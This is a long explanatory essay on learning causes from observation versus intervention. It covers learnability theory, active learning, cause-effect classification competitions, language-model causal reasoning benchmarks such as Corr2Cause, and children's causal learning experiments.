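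Johnson raises a different objection, that the argument confuses two meanings of "learnable". Gold's learner must succeed on every possible text, however perverse, but has no time limit. A child has to learn within a few years, but only in normal surroundings, and her language only has to be close to her parents'. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that causes no problems for people who use calculators.

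This seems right, since no parent speaks to a child in the way the recipe requires. The theorem also leaves open whether the limits on a child's guesses are innate. Accepting approximate answers doesn't necessarily remove the difficulty. *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (2021) extends Gold's result from exact learning to general measures of closeness. It includes a measure under which a class like Gold's becomes learnable, but treats such measures as irrelevant to how people learn.

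### A thousand examples or ten questions

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning that is closer to ordinary practice. The examples are drawn at random, not chosen to mislead the learner, and the answer only has to be nearly right. In the version in Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), the learner receives correctly labelled inputs drawn from a probability distribution D, which it doesn't know, and must produce a rule for labelling new ones. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new input drawn from D.

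The learner also receives two small numbers, ε and δ. It must produce a rule h such that

P(error(h) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

whatever the distribution D and whichever rule in the given class is the true one. This is called probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning. The "probably" refers to δ, the allowed chance of an unlucky sample, and the "approximately" to ε. For the learning to count as efficient, the running time must grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

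Suppose a buzzer sounds whenever its dial, which runs from 0 to 1, is at or above some cut-off. The learner wants to find the cut-off to within a thousandth.

A passive learner reads a list of settings that somebody else picked at random, each marked "sounds" or "silent". It can guess that the cut-off is the lowest setting that sounded. This guess is off by more than a thousandth only if no setting on the list fell in the thousandth just above the true cut-off. With m examples, this has probability 0.999^m, which is 37% for 1,000 examples and 5% for 3,000.

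A learner that can turn the dial starts at 0.5. If the buzzer sounds, it tries 0.25 next, and if not, it tries 0.75. Each answer halves the range in which the cut-off could lie, so ten questions shrink it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is enough.

The passive learner would need about three million examples to locate the cut-off to within a millionth with the same 95% confidence, while the learner that asks questions would need twenty questions. In general, according to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), learning a cut-off with an error of at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels for a passive learner and log(1/ε) for an active one, an exponential speed-up. This assumes that the labels are never wrong. If the buzzer failed to sound at 0.5 when it should have, a learner that never repeated a question would search the wrong half of the dial from then on.

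A learner that chooses its examples need never do worse than a passive one, because it can always pick them at random and then do what the passive learner would. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) makes this point and finds that how much choosing helps depends on the class of rules. For example, suppose the buzzer sounds only within a band a thousandth wide, somewhere on the dial. Silence at 0.5 no longer tells the learner which way to go, and it may have to try about a thousand settings before it hears anything. After that, it can find both edges of the band by halving.

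In an even harder case, similar to one Angluin analyses, a panel has 20 on/off switches and the buzzer sounds for exactly one combination. Finding it by trying combinations could take 1,048,575 questions, because each failure rules out only one combination.

### Pressing the buttons yourself

The best-known case in which asking questions helps a learner is that of finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moving from state to state, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in.

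A simple example is a lamp with a push button. The lamp starts on, goes off at the first press, and comes back on at every third press. It has three states, but an observer sees only "on" and "off".

In 1987 Dana Angluin published an algorithm for learning such machines that uses two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the machine accepts a particular string, which here means asking whether the lamp is on after a given number of presses. An equivalence query presents a guess about the whole machine, and a teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample. On the lamp, the algorithm works like this:

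1. The learner finds that the lamp is on after no presses, off after one and off after two. It guesses that the first press turns the lamp off for good.
2. The teacher replies that the lamp is on after three presses.
3. The learner realises that one press and two presses must lead to different states. The lamp is off in both, but one more press turns it on only in the second.
4. The learner asks about four and five presses and finds the lamp off both times. It concludes that three presses bring the machine back to the start, and guesses a loop of three states. The teacher confirms this.

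The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

Few teachers could confirm a guess about a whole machine, so Angluin shows how to test the guess on random labelled examples instead. If a guess is wrong on at least 1% of examples, the chance that 500 random examples all agree with it is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. The learner then gets an answer that is probably approximately correct instead of exact. But it still has to choose strings of its own to ask about. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* notes that equivalence queries, which ask whether a whole guess is right, are not enough on their own to learn the languages of finite automata in polynomial time.

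In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant (1994) prove that a learner that could efficiently learn finite automata from random labelled examples alone could also break well-known codes.

One of these is RSA, which uses two public numbers, N and e. N is the product of two large secret primes, and e is an exponent. To encrypt a number x, the sender calculates xᵉ and takes the remainder after dividing by N. With toy values of N = 33 and e = 3, 4 becomes 31, which is the remainder when 4³, or 64, is divided by 33. In the same way, 5 becomes 26.

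Anybody can encrypt, so an eavesdropper can make as many labelled examples as she likes. Each example is an encrypted number, labelled by whether the original was odd or even. The encrypted number 31 is labelled "even" because its original was even, and 26 is labelled "odd". Alexi and colleagues had already shown that if an algorithm could learn from these examples to label new encrypted numbers even slightly better than chance, the eavesdropper could recover whole messages. Yet the rule is simple for someone with the secret key. Kearns and Valiant restate the problem to make the rule simpler still, then show that an efficient method for learning finite automata would give an efficient method for learning this rule.

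The proof rests on the cryptographic assumption that at least one of three problems has no polynomial-time algorithm: decrypting RSA without the key, factoring a product of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, or recognising which numbers are squares in arithmetic modulo a product of two unknown primes. A large enough quantum computer could solve all three, so the result applies to conventional computers.

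If the assumption holds, the task is infeasible from random examples alone but feasible when the learner can also try its own strings. The random examples still contain enough information. A learner with unlimited computing time could check small automata one by one until it found one that fitted a large sample, and that automaton would probably be approximately correct.

Some classes cannot be learned efficiently even by a learner that can ask questions. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov (1991) proved, under the same assumptions as Kearns and Valiant, that no efficient learner can predict general logical formulas or context-free grammars, with or without membership queries. In their proof, making a membership query is like asking for a message to be decrypted, and the codes they used stay secure even if an attacker can have other messages decrypted before seeing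 the one to break.

### Is an experiment a chosen question?

Lange and Kording point out that intervening makes causal learning close to supervised learning, with the intervention as the input and its outcome as the label. Turning the buzzer's dial was an experiment of this kind, but the other results about chosen questions may not all apply to experiments.

But learning theory usually assumes that an input has the same label however the learner obtained it. If the cut-off is 0.6, the buzzer sounds at 0.7 whether the learner chose that setting or found it on a list. That is why the passive learner eventually reaches the same answer. This assumption can fail for the lamp and the buzzer. When a hidden fluctuation drives both, the buzzer sounds in 80% of the entries in which the lamp happens to be on, but only 50% of the time when somebody forces the lamp on.

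A learner can also choose its questions without intervening in anything. Suppose it can look up any entry in the log and asks only for entries with the lamp on. The buzzer will still have sounded in 80% of them. Choosing questions and intervening are therefore separate abilities.

| What the learner does | Does it choose? | Has anyone intervened? | Can it tell the three wirings apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
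| Reads the log in order | No | No | No |
| Picks which log entries to look up | Yes | No | No |
| Reads a record of somebody setting each device by coin toss | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sets each device by coin toss itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Interaction has two advantages. Intervening can answer questions that no amount of passive observation could, and choosing what to ask can reduce the data or computing needed to reach an answer. The cut-off example shows a saving in data and the results on automata show a saving in computing time, but neither shows that a passive learner lacks the information it needs.

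Gold's theorem comes closer, because the learner from text never has enough data to be sure. But different languages have different texts, so anyone who could see the whole infinite text would know which language it was. In the lamp and buzzer example, an infinite log would look the same for all three wirings. The learner from text also needs negative examples, which it could get without choosing anything.

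Valiant's definition measures error on the same distribution that supplied the training examples, as Kearns and Valiant note, so it doesn't reveal the problem with the log either. A learner trained on the log could predict new entries as well as anyone can and still be wrong about what happens when somebody forces the lamp on, because forcing it changes the distribution.

The more informative the experiments a learner can read about, the less it gains by choosing its own. Suppose one of 1,000 switches drives the buzzer. If the engineer's notebook describes flipping one randomly chosen switch at a time, a reader may need a thousand entries or more. A learner at the panel can turn on half of the remaining candidates each time and find the switch in ten trials. But if the engineer set every switch by coin toss in every trial, each entry rules out about half of the remaining wrong switches. After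 17 entries, there is less than a 1% chance that any wrong switch is left, so the reader needs only about seven more trials than the learner at the panel.

Johnson answered the argument from Gold's theorem by saying that the troublesome cases hardly ever come up in normal life. That reply seems much less plausible as a defence of learning causes passively. Lange and Kording think the environment people live in is almost always confounded. In one of their examples, the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, perhaps because they have more aptitude for the subject. A learner that had only seen records of study time and grades might advise struggling students to work less.

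## What does a machine learn from examples labelled with the causal answer?

A learner that had seen only records of study time and grades would give better advice if somebody told it what caused what. That answer would settle only one case, but a machine given thousands of tables, each with its causal answer, might learn what a table tends to look like when its first column causes its second, and then judge new tables without help. In 2013 the machine-learning researcher Isabelle Guyon organized a public competition based on this idea.

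### A competition for finding causes

*Discriminant Learning Machines*, a chapter by Kalainathan, Goudet, Guyon and colleagues, describes the competition's rules. The organisers handed out 12,081 two-column tables, each labelled with one of four answers: X causes Y, Y causes X, a hidden variable causes both, or the two are unrelated. Over five months, 266 teams entered programs, which the organisers scored on 4,050 new tables. A second round in 2014 rewarded speed as well as accuracy. *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference* (2015), by Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues, who took part in that round, reports 16,199 labelled tables for training.

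The organisers used background knowledge to label the roughly 18% of tables that held real measurements, from fields such as medicine, ecology and engineering. Age causes wage, for example, because a pay rise doesn't make anyone older, whereas people tend to earn more as they gain seniority. For most of the other tables, the organisers took a real column as the cause and used a computer to calculate an effect from it, with some random noise.

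Each program had to give every table a number that was large and positive for "X causes Y", large and negative for "Y causes X", and near zero otherwise. The score was roughly the chance that a table in which X causes Y got a higher number than a table in which it doesn't, averaged with the same measure for the opposite direction. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The winner, ProtoML, scored 0.82. It could calculate more than 20,000 statistics for each table, and training on the labels determined which of them affected its answers.

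So the labels did teach the programs something about direction, but it is harder to say what, because training on labels rewards the use of any clue that goes with the right answer. Kalainathan and colleagues give the example of an experimenter who measures how bright a bulb looks at different voltages. The experimenter sets the voltage in even steps, so the voltage column has only a few distinct values, while the brightness column has many. A program trained on such tables could learn that the column with fewer values is the cause, and it would do well until it was given a table in which nobody had set either variable. The organisers removed this clue by rounding both columns to similar sets of levels, but they could only remove the clues they had thought of.

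After the first round, they tried three of the best programs on 3,648 new pairs from a simulator of gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli*. They ran each program as it was, then trained it on half of the new pairs and tested it on the other half.

| Program | Score without new training | Score after training on the new source |
|---|---|---|
| Jarfo | 0.873 | 0.997 |
| ProtoML | 0.809 | 0.991 |
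| FirfiD | 0.596 | 0.984 |

Jarfo and ProtoML transferred fairly well, but FirfiD's performance fell most of the way to chance. All three were nearly perfect when trained on labels from the simulator itself. A biologist studying real genes lacks such labels, which is the reason for using the program.

### Turning a table into a list of numbers

The entry by Lopez-Paz and colleagues came third in the 2014 round. It scored 0.74 according to their paper and 0.719 according to Kalainathan and colleagues, against about 0.82 for the winner. It was much simpler than its rivals, though, because nobody had to invent statistics for it. It is the method from *The Randomized Causation Coefficient*, and it works like this:

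1. The program picks a random wave, cos(wx + b), where w and b are random numbers.
2. It finds the height of the wave at every value in the X column and takes the average. If the column contains 0, 1 and 2 and the wave is cos(x), the heights are 1, 0.54 and −0.42, and the average is 0.37.
3. It does this with a thousand waves, which gives a thousand numbers. It then does the same for the Y column and, with waves in two dimensions, for both columns together.
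4. It passes the whole list, with the table's label, to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that vote on the answer.

One average carries very little information. But with enough waves, two tables will have the same averages only if their values follow the same distribution, so the list of averages keeps almost everything that might help determine the causal direction.

The researchers wanted to test the method on 82 real cause-effect pairs from an earlier version of the collection that includes altitude and temperature. Because 82 pairs were too few to train on, the researchers simulated 10,000 tables for training. The simulator drew the cause from a mixture of bell curves, turned it into an effect with a random smooth curve, and added noise. The researchers included each table twice, the second time with its columns swapped and its label reversed, so that a program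 could not gain by favouring one answer.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues chose the simulator's five settings, such as the number of bell curves and the amount of noise, by looking at the 82 real tables. For each real table, they found the simulated table with the most similar list of numbers, and they picked the settings that made these differences smallest overall. They therefore fitted the training data to the same tables they would test the program on, although they didn't use the real labels to do so.

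The classifier got 81.61% of the directions right. With only 82 pairs, luck could have moved that score by about eight points either way, but even the low end is far better than a coin toss. The score is also well above the 63% that Mooij and colleagues reported for the additive-noise method on a slightly larger version of the collection.

On the competition's data, a version of the classifier also correctly distinguished confounded pairs from directly causal ones 80% of the time. It may have learned to recognise how the organisers made the confounded tables, which they did by starting from three artificial variables and then substituting real values. That could explain how it distinguished the pairs even though the log of the lamp and the buzzer fitted all three wirings.

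Existing methods each rely on special assumptions, such as linear effects or additive noise, which are often hard to check. Lopez-Paz and colleagues wrote that learning from labelled examples would "greatly reduce the need of explicitly crafting identifiability conditions", the conditions under which the answer can be determined from the data.

They also proved that the classifier's error approaches the lowest possible for its type of rule as the number of tables and the number of rows in each grow. As in Valiant's definition of learning, the guarantee applies only if new examples come from the same source as the training examples. They call this source the Mother distribution. They conceded that for some sources, such as linear effects with Gaussian noise, even someone who knows the distribution of X and Y exactly can't predict the label better than chance.

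### Where the assumptions went

A well-trained classifier of this kind estimates a proportion. Of the training tables that looked like this one, how many had the label "X causes Y"? By Bayes' rule, if every table has one of the two directions,

P(X → Y | table) = P(table | X → Y) P(X → Y) / [P(table | X → Y) P(X → Y) + P(table | Y → X) P(Y → X)]

where all the probabilities on the right describe the training examples.

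Suppose somebody trains a classifier on simulated logs of lamps and buzzers, and both wirings produce each log equally often. Then P(table | X → Y) equals P(table | Y → X), and the formula reduces to P(X → Y), the share of simulated panels in which the lamp drives the buzzer. If that share is 70%, the classifier will output 0.7 for every log. Treating that output as a prediction that the lamp drives the buzzer will give the correct wiring for about 70% of new simulated panels, even though the logs contain no evidence about the wiring. If only half of real panels have that wiring, the prediction will be correct for about half of them.

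A carelessly designed simulator could make the classifier look even better. If the two devices agreed 80% of the time in every lamp-driven panel and 90% of the time in every buzzer-driven one, the classifier could get every simulated panel right from the agreement rate alone. That rate would be useless on real panels unless they happened to follow the same pattern.

Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, tested whether a modern network behaves this way. They studied CSIvA, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that takes in a whole table and outputs a causal graph. They trained it on 15,000 simulated tables, each with 1,500 rows, in which either X caused Y or Y caused X. For each training run, they chose the type of equation linking cause and effect and the distribution of the noise.

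The researchers measured error with the structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows you would have to add, remove or flip to turn the predicted graph into the true one. When the graph has a single arrow, the distance is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average distance is the share of wrong answers, and guessing at random would average 0.5. They trained each version of the network three times and tested each copy on 1,500 new tables.

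When the new tables came from the same class of models as the training tables, the error was usually close to zero, about as low as with methods that specialists had designed for that class. When the type of equation changed, for example from linear to nonlinear, the error rose to about 0.5. When the equations stayed the same and only the noise distribution changed, performance often got worse, and the researchers found it hard to predict when.

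A network could fail on unfamiliar tables simply because its training included none like them. Montagna and colleagues therefore also tried cases in which training should make no difference. One uses a known coincidence in which opposite causal directions produce exactly the same distribution of points. In the first direction, X causes Y. X follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided curve used for extremes, such as a river's highest level each year), and Y = −X + N, where the noise N has the same distribution as X. In the second, Y is the cause and follows a suitable distribution, and X = log(1 + e^(−Y)) plus a different noise term.

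When trained only on tables that started with X, or only on tables that started with Y, the network learned to recognise the direction of those tables. When half the training tables came from each model, its error was about 0.5, as Bayes' rule predicts. The same data could therefore lead to a confident answer or one no better than chance, depending on the rest of the training set. None of the networks beat chance on linear models with Gaussian noise, whose causal direction can't be determined from observation, even after training on such models.

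Researchers who train on labelled examples still have to make assumptions, despite the hope that labels would free them from having to state conditions in advance. Choosing what to simulate when training CSIvA builds in assumptions, just as choosing the additive-noise method means assuming additive noise.

This move has an advantage because a training set can combine many assumptions. When Montagna and colleagues divided the 15,000 tables among different types of equation, the error on linear and nonlinear test tables was about 0.2, compared with about 0.5 for networks trained on the wrong type. Mixing noise distributions brought the error below 0.1 for all but one type of noise. The researchers also show that coincidences like the Gumbel example are extremely rare within a broad family of models, so adding classes to the training set should introduce few new ambiguities.

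A training mix can cover the few common types of equation but not every noise distribution, because there are infinitely many. Many traditional methods, by contrast, accept any noise but only certain types of equation. All these experiments used one network design and two variables with no confounders, so they show the problem in its mildest form.

### Simulated experiments and home-made labels

The label can be the result of an experiment instead of an arrow in a causal graph. A simulator can supply such labels because it can intervene freely on its own systems. In *Do-PFN* (2025), Robertson, Reuter and colleagues pretrained a transformer on a wide variety of simulated causal systems. The input was a table of observations, and the target was what happened in the same system when the simulator forced a variable to some value. The trained network estimates the effects of interventions from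 a new table of observations, without being given the causal graph.

This does not get around the hierarchy theorem, because Bayes' rule still applies. Suppose such a network is trained on equal numbers of three kinds of panel, in which the lamp drives the buzzer, the buzzer drives the lamp, or a hidden fluctuation drives both. Given the familiar log, it should estimate the probability that the buzzer sounds when somebody forces the lamp on as 0.6, the average of the correct answers for the three kinds (0.8, 0.5 and 0.5). That is the best estimate for a panel picked at random from the simulator, but it is wrong for every one of the panels.

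When the training tables don't resemble the table of interest, another remedy is to make new training tables from that table. Researchers call this test-time training, because the training happens after the test data arrive. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applies it to data from experiments. The method also allows for records that show which session each entry came from but not which variables the experimenters manipulated.

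Their method first puts all the sessions in one table and adds a column for each experimental session to mark its rows. It then starts from a rough causal graph and repeatedly adds, removes or reverses an arrow at random. It keeps every change that improves the fit to the data and some that make it worse. For each graph it accepts, it estimates the probabilities from the real data and generates a new table, which it labels with the graph. It can produce any number of these labelled tables. Finally, it trains a classifier on them and applies it to the original data.

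Chen and colleagues report better results than rival methods on a range of standard test networks. They train the classifier to predict only the parts of the graph that are the same in every graph compatible with the data. They argue that the other arrows have no stable association with the data for it to learn, and they don't claim to recover more than the data can determine. Their stated assumptions include faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

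In Guyon's competition, the label "Age causes wage" added knowledge that was not in the table. Here, a program derives the labels from the table and some assumptions, so training on them can make the analysis more accurate but cannot settle any question that the data and assumptions leave open.

### Causal questions in words

Classifiers like these work on columns of numbers, but language models can also train on examples of causal reasoning. The input is a description of some correlations and a causal claim, and the label is whether the claim follows from the correlations. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known test of this kind, Corr2Cause, which is built from every type of causal graph with two to six variables.

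A typical question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then proposes a causal relation between two of them. The proposed relation counts as valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the description. For the panel, the description might be that the lamp, the buzzer and the fan all correlate, but the lamp and the fan are independent given the buzzer. If the proposed relation is "the buzzer directly causes the fan", the right answer is "invalid". The claim is true if the lamp drives the buzzer and the buzzer drives the fan, but false if that chain runs backwards, and the description fits both graphs because they are Markov equivalent. The questions rule out hidden variables and use letters as variable names, so knowledge about real lamps doesn't help.

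About 15% of the claims in the test set are valid, so a model that always answers "invalid" is right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore report the F1 score, which depends on precision (the share of a model's "valid" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of valid claims that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale up to 100, GPT-4 scored 29.08 and random guessing scored 20.38. That gap overstates GPT-4's ability, because one version of GPT-3 scored 26.43 by answering "valid" to every question. The best of the 17 models, a much smaller one called BART MNLI, scored 33.38.

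Scores rose sharply after fine-tuning (further training) on about 206,000 labelled questions, to above 90 for many models. To test whether these models had learned to reason, Jin and colleagues changed the questions in two ways that left the causal problem unchanged. In one test, they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. In the other, they reworded the causal claims.

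| Fine-tuned model | Original test | Variables renamed | Claims reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 67.87 | 55.45 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.98 | 53.92 | 56.41 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.52 | 46.96 | 65.01 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.29 | 31.99 | 55.95 |

Someone who understood why a collider reveals its causal direction would reach the same answer if it were called Y instead of B. After the variables were renamed, GPT2-Large scored only a few points above a model that answers "valid" every time, so its earlier score of 94.29 must have come mostly from patterns in the wording. The other three models kept more of what they had learned. RoBERTa-Large still scored about 75 on direct causes, but only 29 on one kind of indirect cause.

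Despite this result, labels might still teach this kind of reasoning if the examples were more varied. The training questions used a vocabulary of about 65 words, with the same letters and the same few sentence patterns throughout, so a model could rely on the names without being penalised. CSIvA had the same problem with unfamiliar equations, and more varied examples helped.

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024), Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues trained a small transformer on many worked examples of the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The examples used short chains, with some variations, but the model also answered correctly about longer chains, chains in reverse order and graphs with branches. It matched or beat several far larger models of the time, including GPT-4. This is good evidence that passive training can teach a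 model a causal rule that it can apply to new cases. But the task was easier than Corr2Cause, because the questions stated every direct causal link and the model only had to follow them.

Scores on Corr2Cause itself have also risen without training on labelled questions. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Their prompt described a standard method called the PC algorithm:

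1. Work out which variables have a direct connection, by removing the link between any two that are independent, either outright or given some of the others.
2. Find the colliders.
3. Fill in any arrow whose opposite would create a loop or an extra collider.
4. Check the claim against every graph that remains.

With all four steps in one prompt, o3-mini scored 66.28 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.57. Their scores rose to 83.83 and 79.83 when each step had its own prompt. These models are almost two years old, so current ones can probably do better. Their success came partly from testimony, since the prompt told them how to find the answer. But correctly applying that method to questions that earlier models had failed is still a skill.

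Other training studies also find that models can keep their gains when the wording changes. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) tested models on calculating causal quantities, such as the average effect of a treatment. A model fine-tuned on labelled examples averaged 0.702, compared with 0.554 for OpenAI's o3. Models trained by reinforcement learning still averaged 85.7% when the researchers rephrased the questions.

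In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes out its own solution and a program rewards it if the final answer is right. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, compared this with fine-tuning on labelled examples, using questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. RLVR generalised better, including from one kind of question to another, but only for certain combinations of model size and training questions, and only if the model was fairly competent to begin with.

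This doesn't show that causal understanding takes interaction with the world, because the model never sets a variable and observes what happens to another. It chooses which solution to write and gets feedback on whether it was right, but the answer key is as fixed as it was for Corr2Cause. Trying out solutions may help a model reason about causes, but it doesn't provide the kind of evidence that comes from forcing the lamp on.

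*CausalDS* (2026) tests causal reasoning in models that analyse data for themselves. In one of its rankings, GPT-6 came first and the older GPT-5.5 came eleventh. The task is too different from Corr2Cause for these results to show how either model would score there.

### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, say they have proved that fine-tuning on any amount of labelled data cannot teach a model to distinguish certain causal graphs. They say the same is true of training on preferences and of putting examples in the prompt.

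Their theorem is about a kernel-type predictor. This turns a question together with a possible answer, z, into a list of numbers φ(z), and scores it with a weighted sum of those numbers. Training adjusts the weights but not the way in which text becomes a list. The theorem also sets a limit, B, on the overall size of the weights, and another, κ, on the size of the lists. If two lists are nearly the same, with a similarity of at least 1 − δ, then

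difference in score ≤ B × κ × √(2δ)

With B = 10 and κ = 1, the scores can differ by at most 1.41 when δ is 0.01, and by at most 0.14 when δ is 0.0001. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks as causal graphs grow, because a right and a wrong answer to the same long question differ in only a few words. Eventually the predictor can't separate them by any useful margin. (The proof also needs the two lists to be the same size. The paper doesn't state this condition, but it would be easy to add.)

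The mathematics has little to do with causation. By the same argument, such a predictor couldn't reliably say whether a very long shopping list included eggs, because the answers "yes" and "no" differ by one word. The theorem doesn't cover a network whose training changes how it represents text, and Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that this kind of learning might avoid the limit. The theorem therefore applies to one simplified model of training, and whether it limits real language models depends on how closely their training fits that model.

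The paper's main illustration is also wrong. The chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃ are Markov equivalent, which is why their descriptions are identical. The paper notes that the descriptions are identical, but says that the graphs are not Markov equivalent and need opposite labels. Corr2Cause never gives them opposite labels, because they are equivalent. If a claim is true of the chain and false of the fork, the right answer is "invalid" whichever graph produced the description, so a model that fails to separate the two is doing what the task requires.

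Roy and Parbhoo propose to get around the obstruction with "interventional" questions. A language model suggests up to eight candidate graphs. A separate program then picks a question to which the candidates imply different answers, such as whether intervening on V₁ would change V₃, and asks the language model. Suppose there are eight equally likely candidates and four match the reply. If the program assumes that replies are right 90% of the time, the probability of each matching graph rises from 0.125 to 0.225, and that of each of the others falls to 0.025. The program repeats this until one graph is much more probable than the rest.

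Roy and Parbhoo call the language model an oracle, but it doesn't force V₁ or observe V₃. It has only the description in the question and whatever it learned in training. If the description fits both the chain and the fork, it doesn't determine what forcing V₁ would do to V₃, and since the variables are only letters, the model has no other knowledge to draw on. They assume the replies are right more often than not. For a question like this, that amounts to assuming the model already has the information an experiment would provide.

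Their guarantee of success is also too strong. With eight candidate graphs and an oracle that is right 99% of the time, their formula gives at least a 92% chance of finding the correct graph after one question. But a single yes-or-no reply can lead to at most two conclusions, so it can't pick out the right graph from eight that reliably.

The procedure still scores highly on Corr2Cause. GLM-5.1, an open model, scored 34.2 when asked the questions directly and 93.2 with the procedure. Roy and Parbhoo take the lower figure to show that raw ability can't solve the task, but Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar had already got 66.28 from an older model with a better prompt. The procedure probably helps for the same reason that prompt did, which is that a model does better on several small questions than on one large one. Roy and Parbhoo's program also does the bookkeeping, so the model has less to get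 wrong.

Their results on a new benchmark, with up to 24 variables, are harder to interpret. They report that a network fine-tuned on labels got 35.1% right on the largest graphs, compared with 79.8% for their procedure. They also say that every claim in the benchmark is false, in which case a program that always answered "invalid" would score 100%, but their table of the data lists about 39% of the claims as true. Until they resolve this contradiction, the low score could mean that the fine-tuned network can't handle large graphs, or merely that it answers "valid" too often.

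## Do people learn causes by acting, by watching or by being told?

Lange and Kording give the usual account of how people learn causes differently from machines trained on labels, which is that people can often avoid the hard problem of working out causes from passive data by intervening and seeing what happens. But their paper also lists demonstration and explanation among the ways people learn. Psychologists have studied all three, often with toys they built themselves so that nobody could already know how the toys worked.

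### Blickets and gears

The best known of these toys is the blicket detector, a machine that lights up and plays music when certain objects are on it. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in *Detecting blickets* (2000). They showed children aged two, three and four that an object called a "blicket" set off the machine. In one task, they tried other objects on the machine and asked which were blickets. In another, they told the children which objects were blickets and asked which would set off the machine.

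Even the two-year-olds sometimes judged objects by what they did rather than by their colour or shape, and sometimes used an object's name to predict what it would do. In a third task, the machine lit up while an object was nearby, but the object wasn't the cause. Children rarely called that object a blicket, so they were doing more than associating objects with the machine lighting up.

The children learned all this without experimenting. An adult put the objects on the machine, and in the second task the children needed only the name.

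In *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions*, Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007) used a harder toy, with a switch and two interlocking gears, A and B. Both gears spin when somebody flips the switch, so watching them doesn't show which gear drives the other, but taking off one gear at a time does.

| How the toy works | Gear B, with A removed and the switch on | Gear A, with B removed and the switch on |
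|---|---|---|
| A drives B | still | spins |
| B drives A | spins | still |
| The switch drives each separately | spins | spins |
| Neither moves without the other | still | still |

In the first experiment, an adult ran these tests in front of 54 children aged about three and a half to five and a half. Each child saw the toy set up in two ways and each time chose one of three pictures of how it might work. Between 65% and 86% chose correctly, depending on the set-up, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. More than half were right both times, compared with the one in nine expected from guessing.

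Another 16 children saw the same gears come off and go back on, but the toy was turned so that they couldn't see the switch. They did no better than chance. The children couldn't tell whether a gear was still because its partner was missing or because the switch was off, just as the reader of the engineer's notebook can't tell which entries the engineer forced.

Children ran the tests themselves only in the last experiment. Schulz and colleagues gave 40 children up to five minutes with the toy, alone or in pairs. Half of those who played alone happened to try a single gear in each position, which produced all the evidence they needed. Pairs did so more often. But when one gear drove the other, only 7 of the 18 children who had produced the full evidence chose the right picture, and 10 said that each gear moved by itself.

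This comparison seems to favour watching, but it isn't fair. The gears in the last experiment looked identical, so the children may have assumed they worked identically, and the useful tests were scattered among a lot of other play. Still, the clearest results from the gear toy come from children who watched an adult.

Slightly older children can choose a good test when the options are simple. Lapidow and Walker told four- to six-year-olds that one cause or several might make a pair of gears turn, and let them choose which gear to remove. Removing the right gear can't show whether the left gear drives it or each moves by itself, because the left one spins either way. The children clearly preferred the removal that would settle the question, and they drew the right conclusion from it.

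### Velcro mittens

Toddlers and preschoolers have been handling things for years, so their success at learning by watching doesn't show that they could have learned without acting. Young babies make a better test. They usually start to reach for things between four and six months, but experimenters can help them pick up toys earlier by giving them Velcro mittens and toys that stick to the mittens when the babies bat at them.

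*The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020), a review, describes an experiment that Rakison and Krogh ran with babies of four and a half months. One group played with toys that stuck to their mittens, and the other group's toys didn't stick. Both groups then watched a red ball run into a green one until they lost interest. The experimenters then reversed the event, much as Leslie and Keeble had done with six-month-olds. Only the babies whose toys had stuck seemed to notice that the causal roles had changed.

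Babies who had made things move perceived one ball as making another move at an age when other babies apparently did not, which fits Reid's view. But the ability didn't carry over to new situations, which is odd if they had acquired anything like a general idea of cause. The two groups had also *seen* different things. A baby wearing sticky mittens repeatedly sees a hand touch a toy and the toy come away with it, and might have learned as much by watching someone else's hand do the same.

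There are also doubts about whether the mittens teach babies to reach, which was their original purpose. Van den Berg and Gredebäck found only weak evidence that they do. *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022) then found no improvement in reaching or grasping among Swedish babies. If the training doesn't change what babies can do, it is harder to argue that acting changed how they see collisions.

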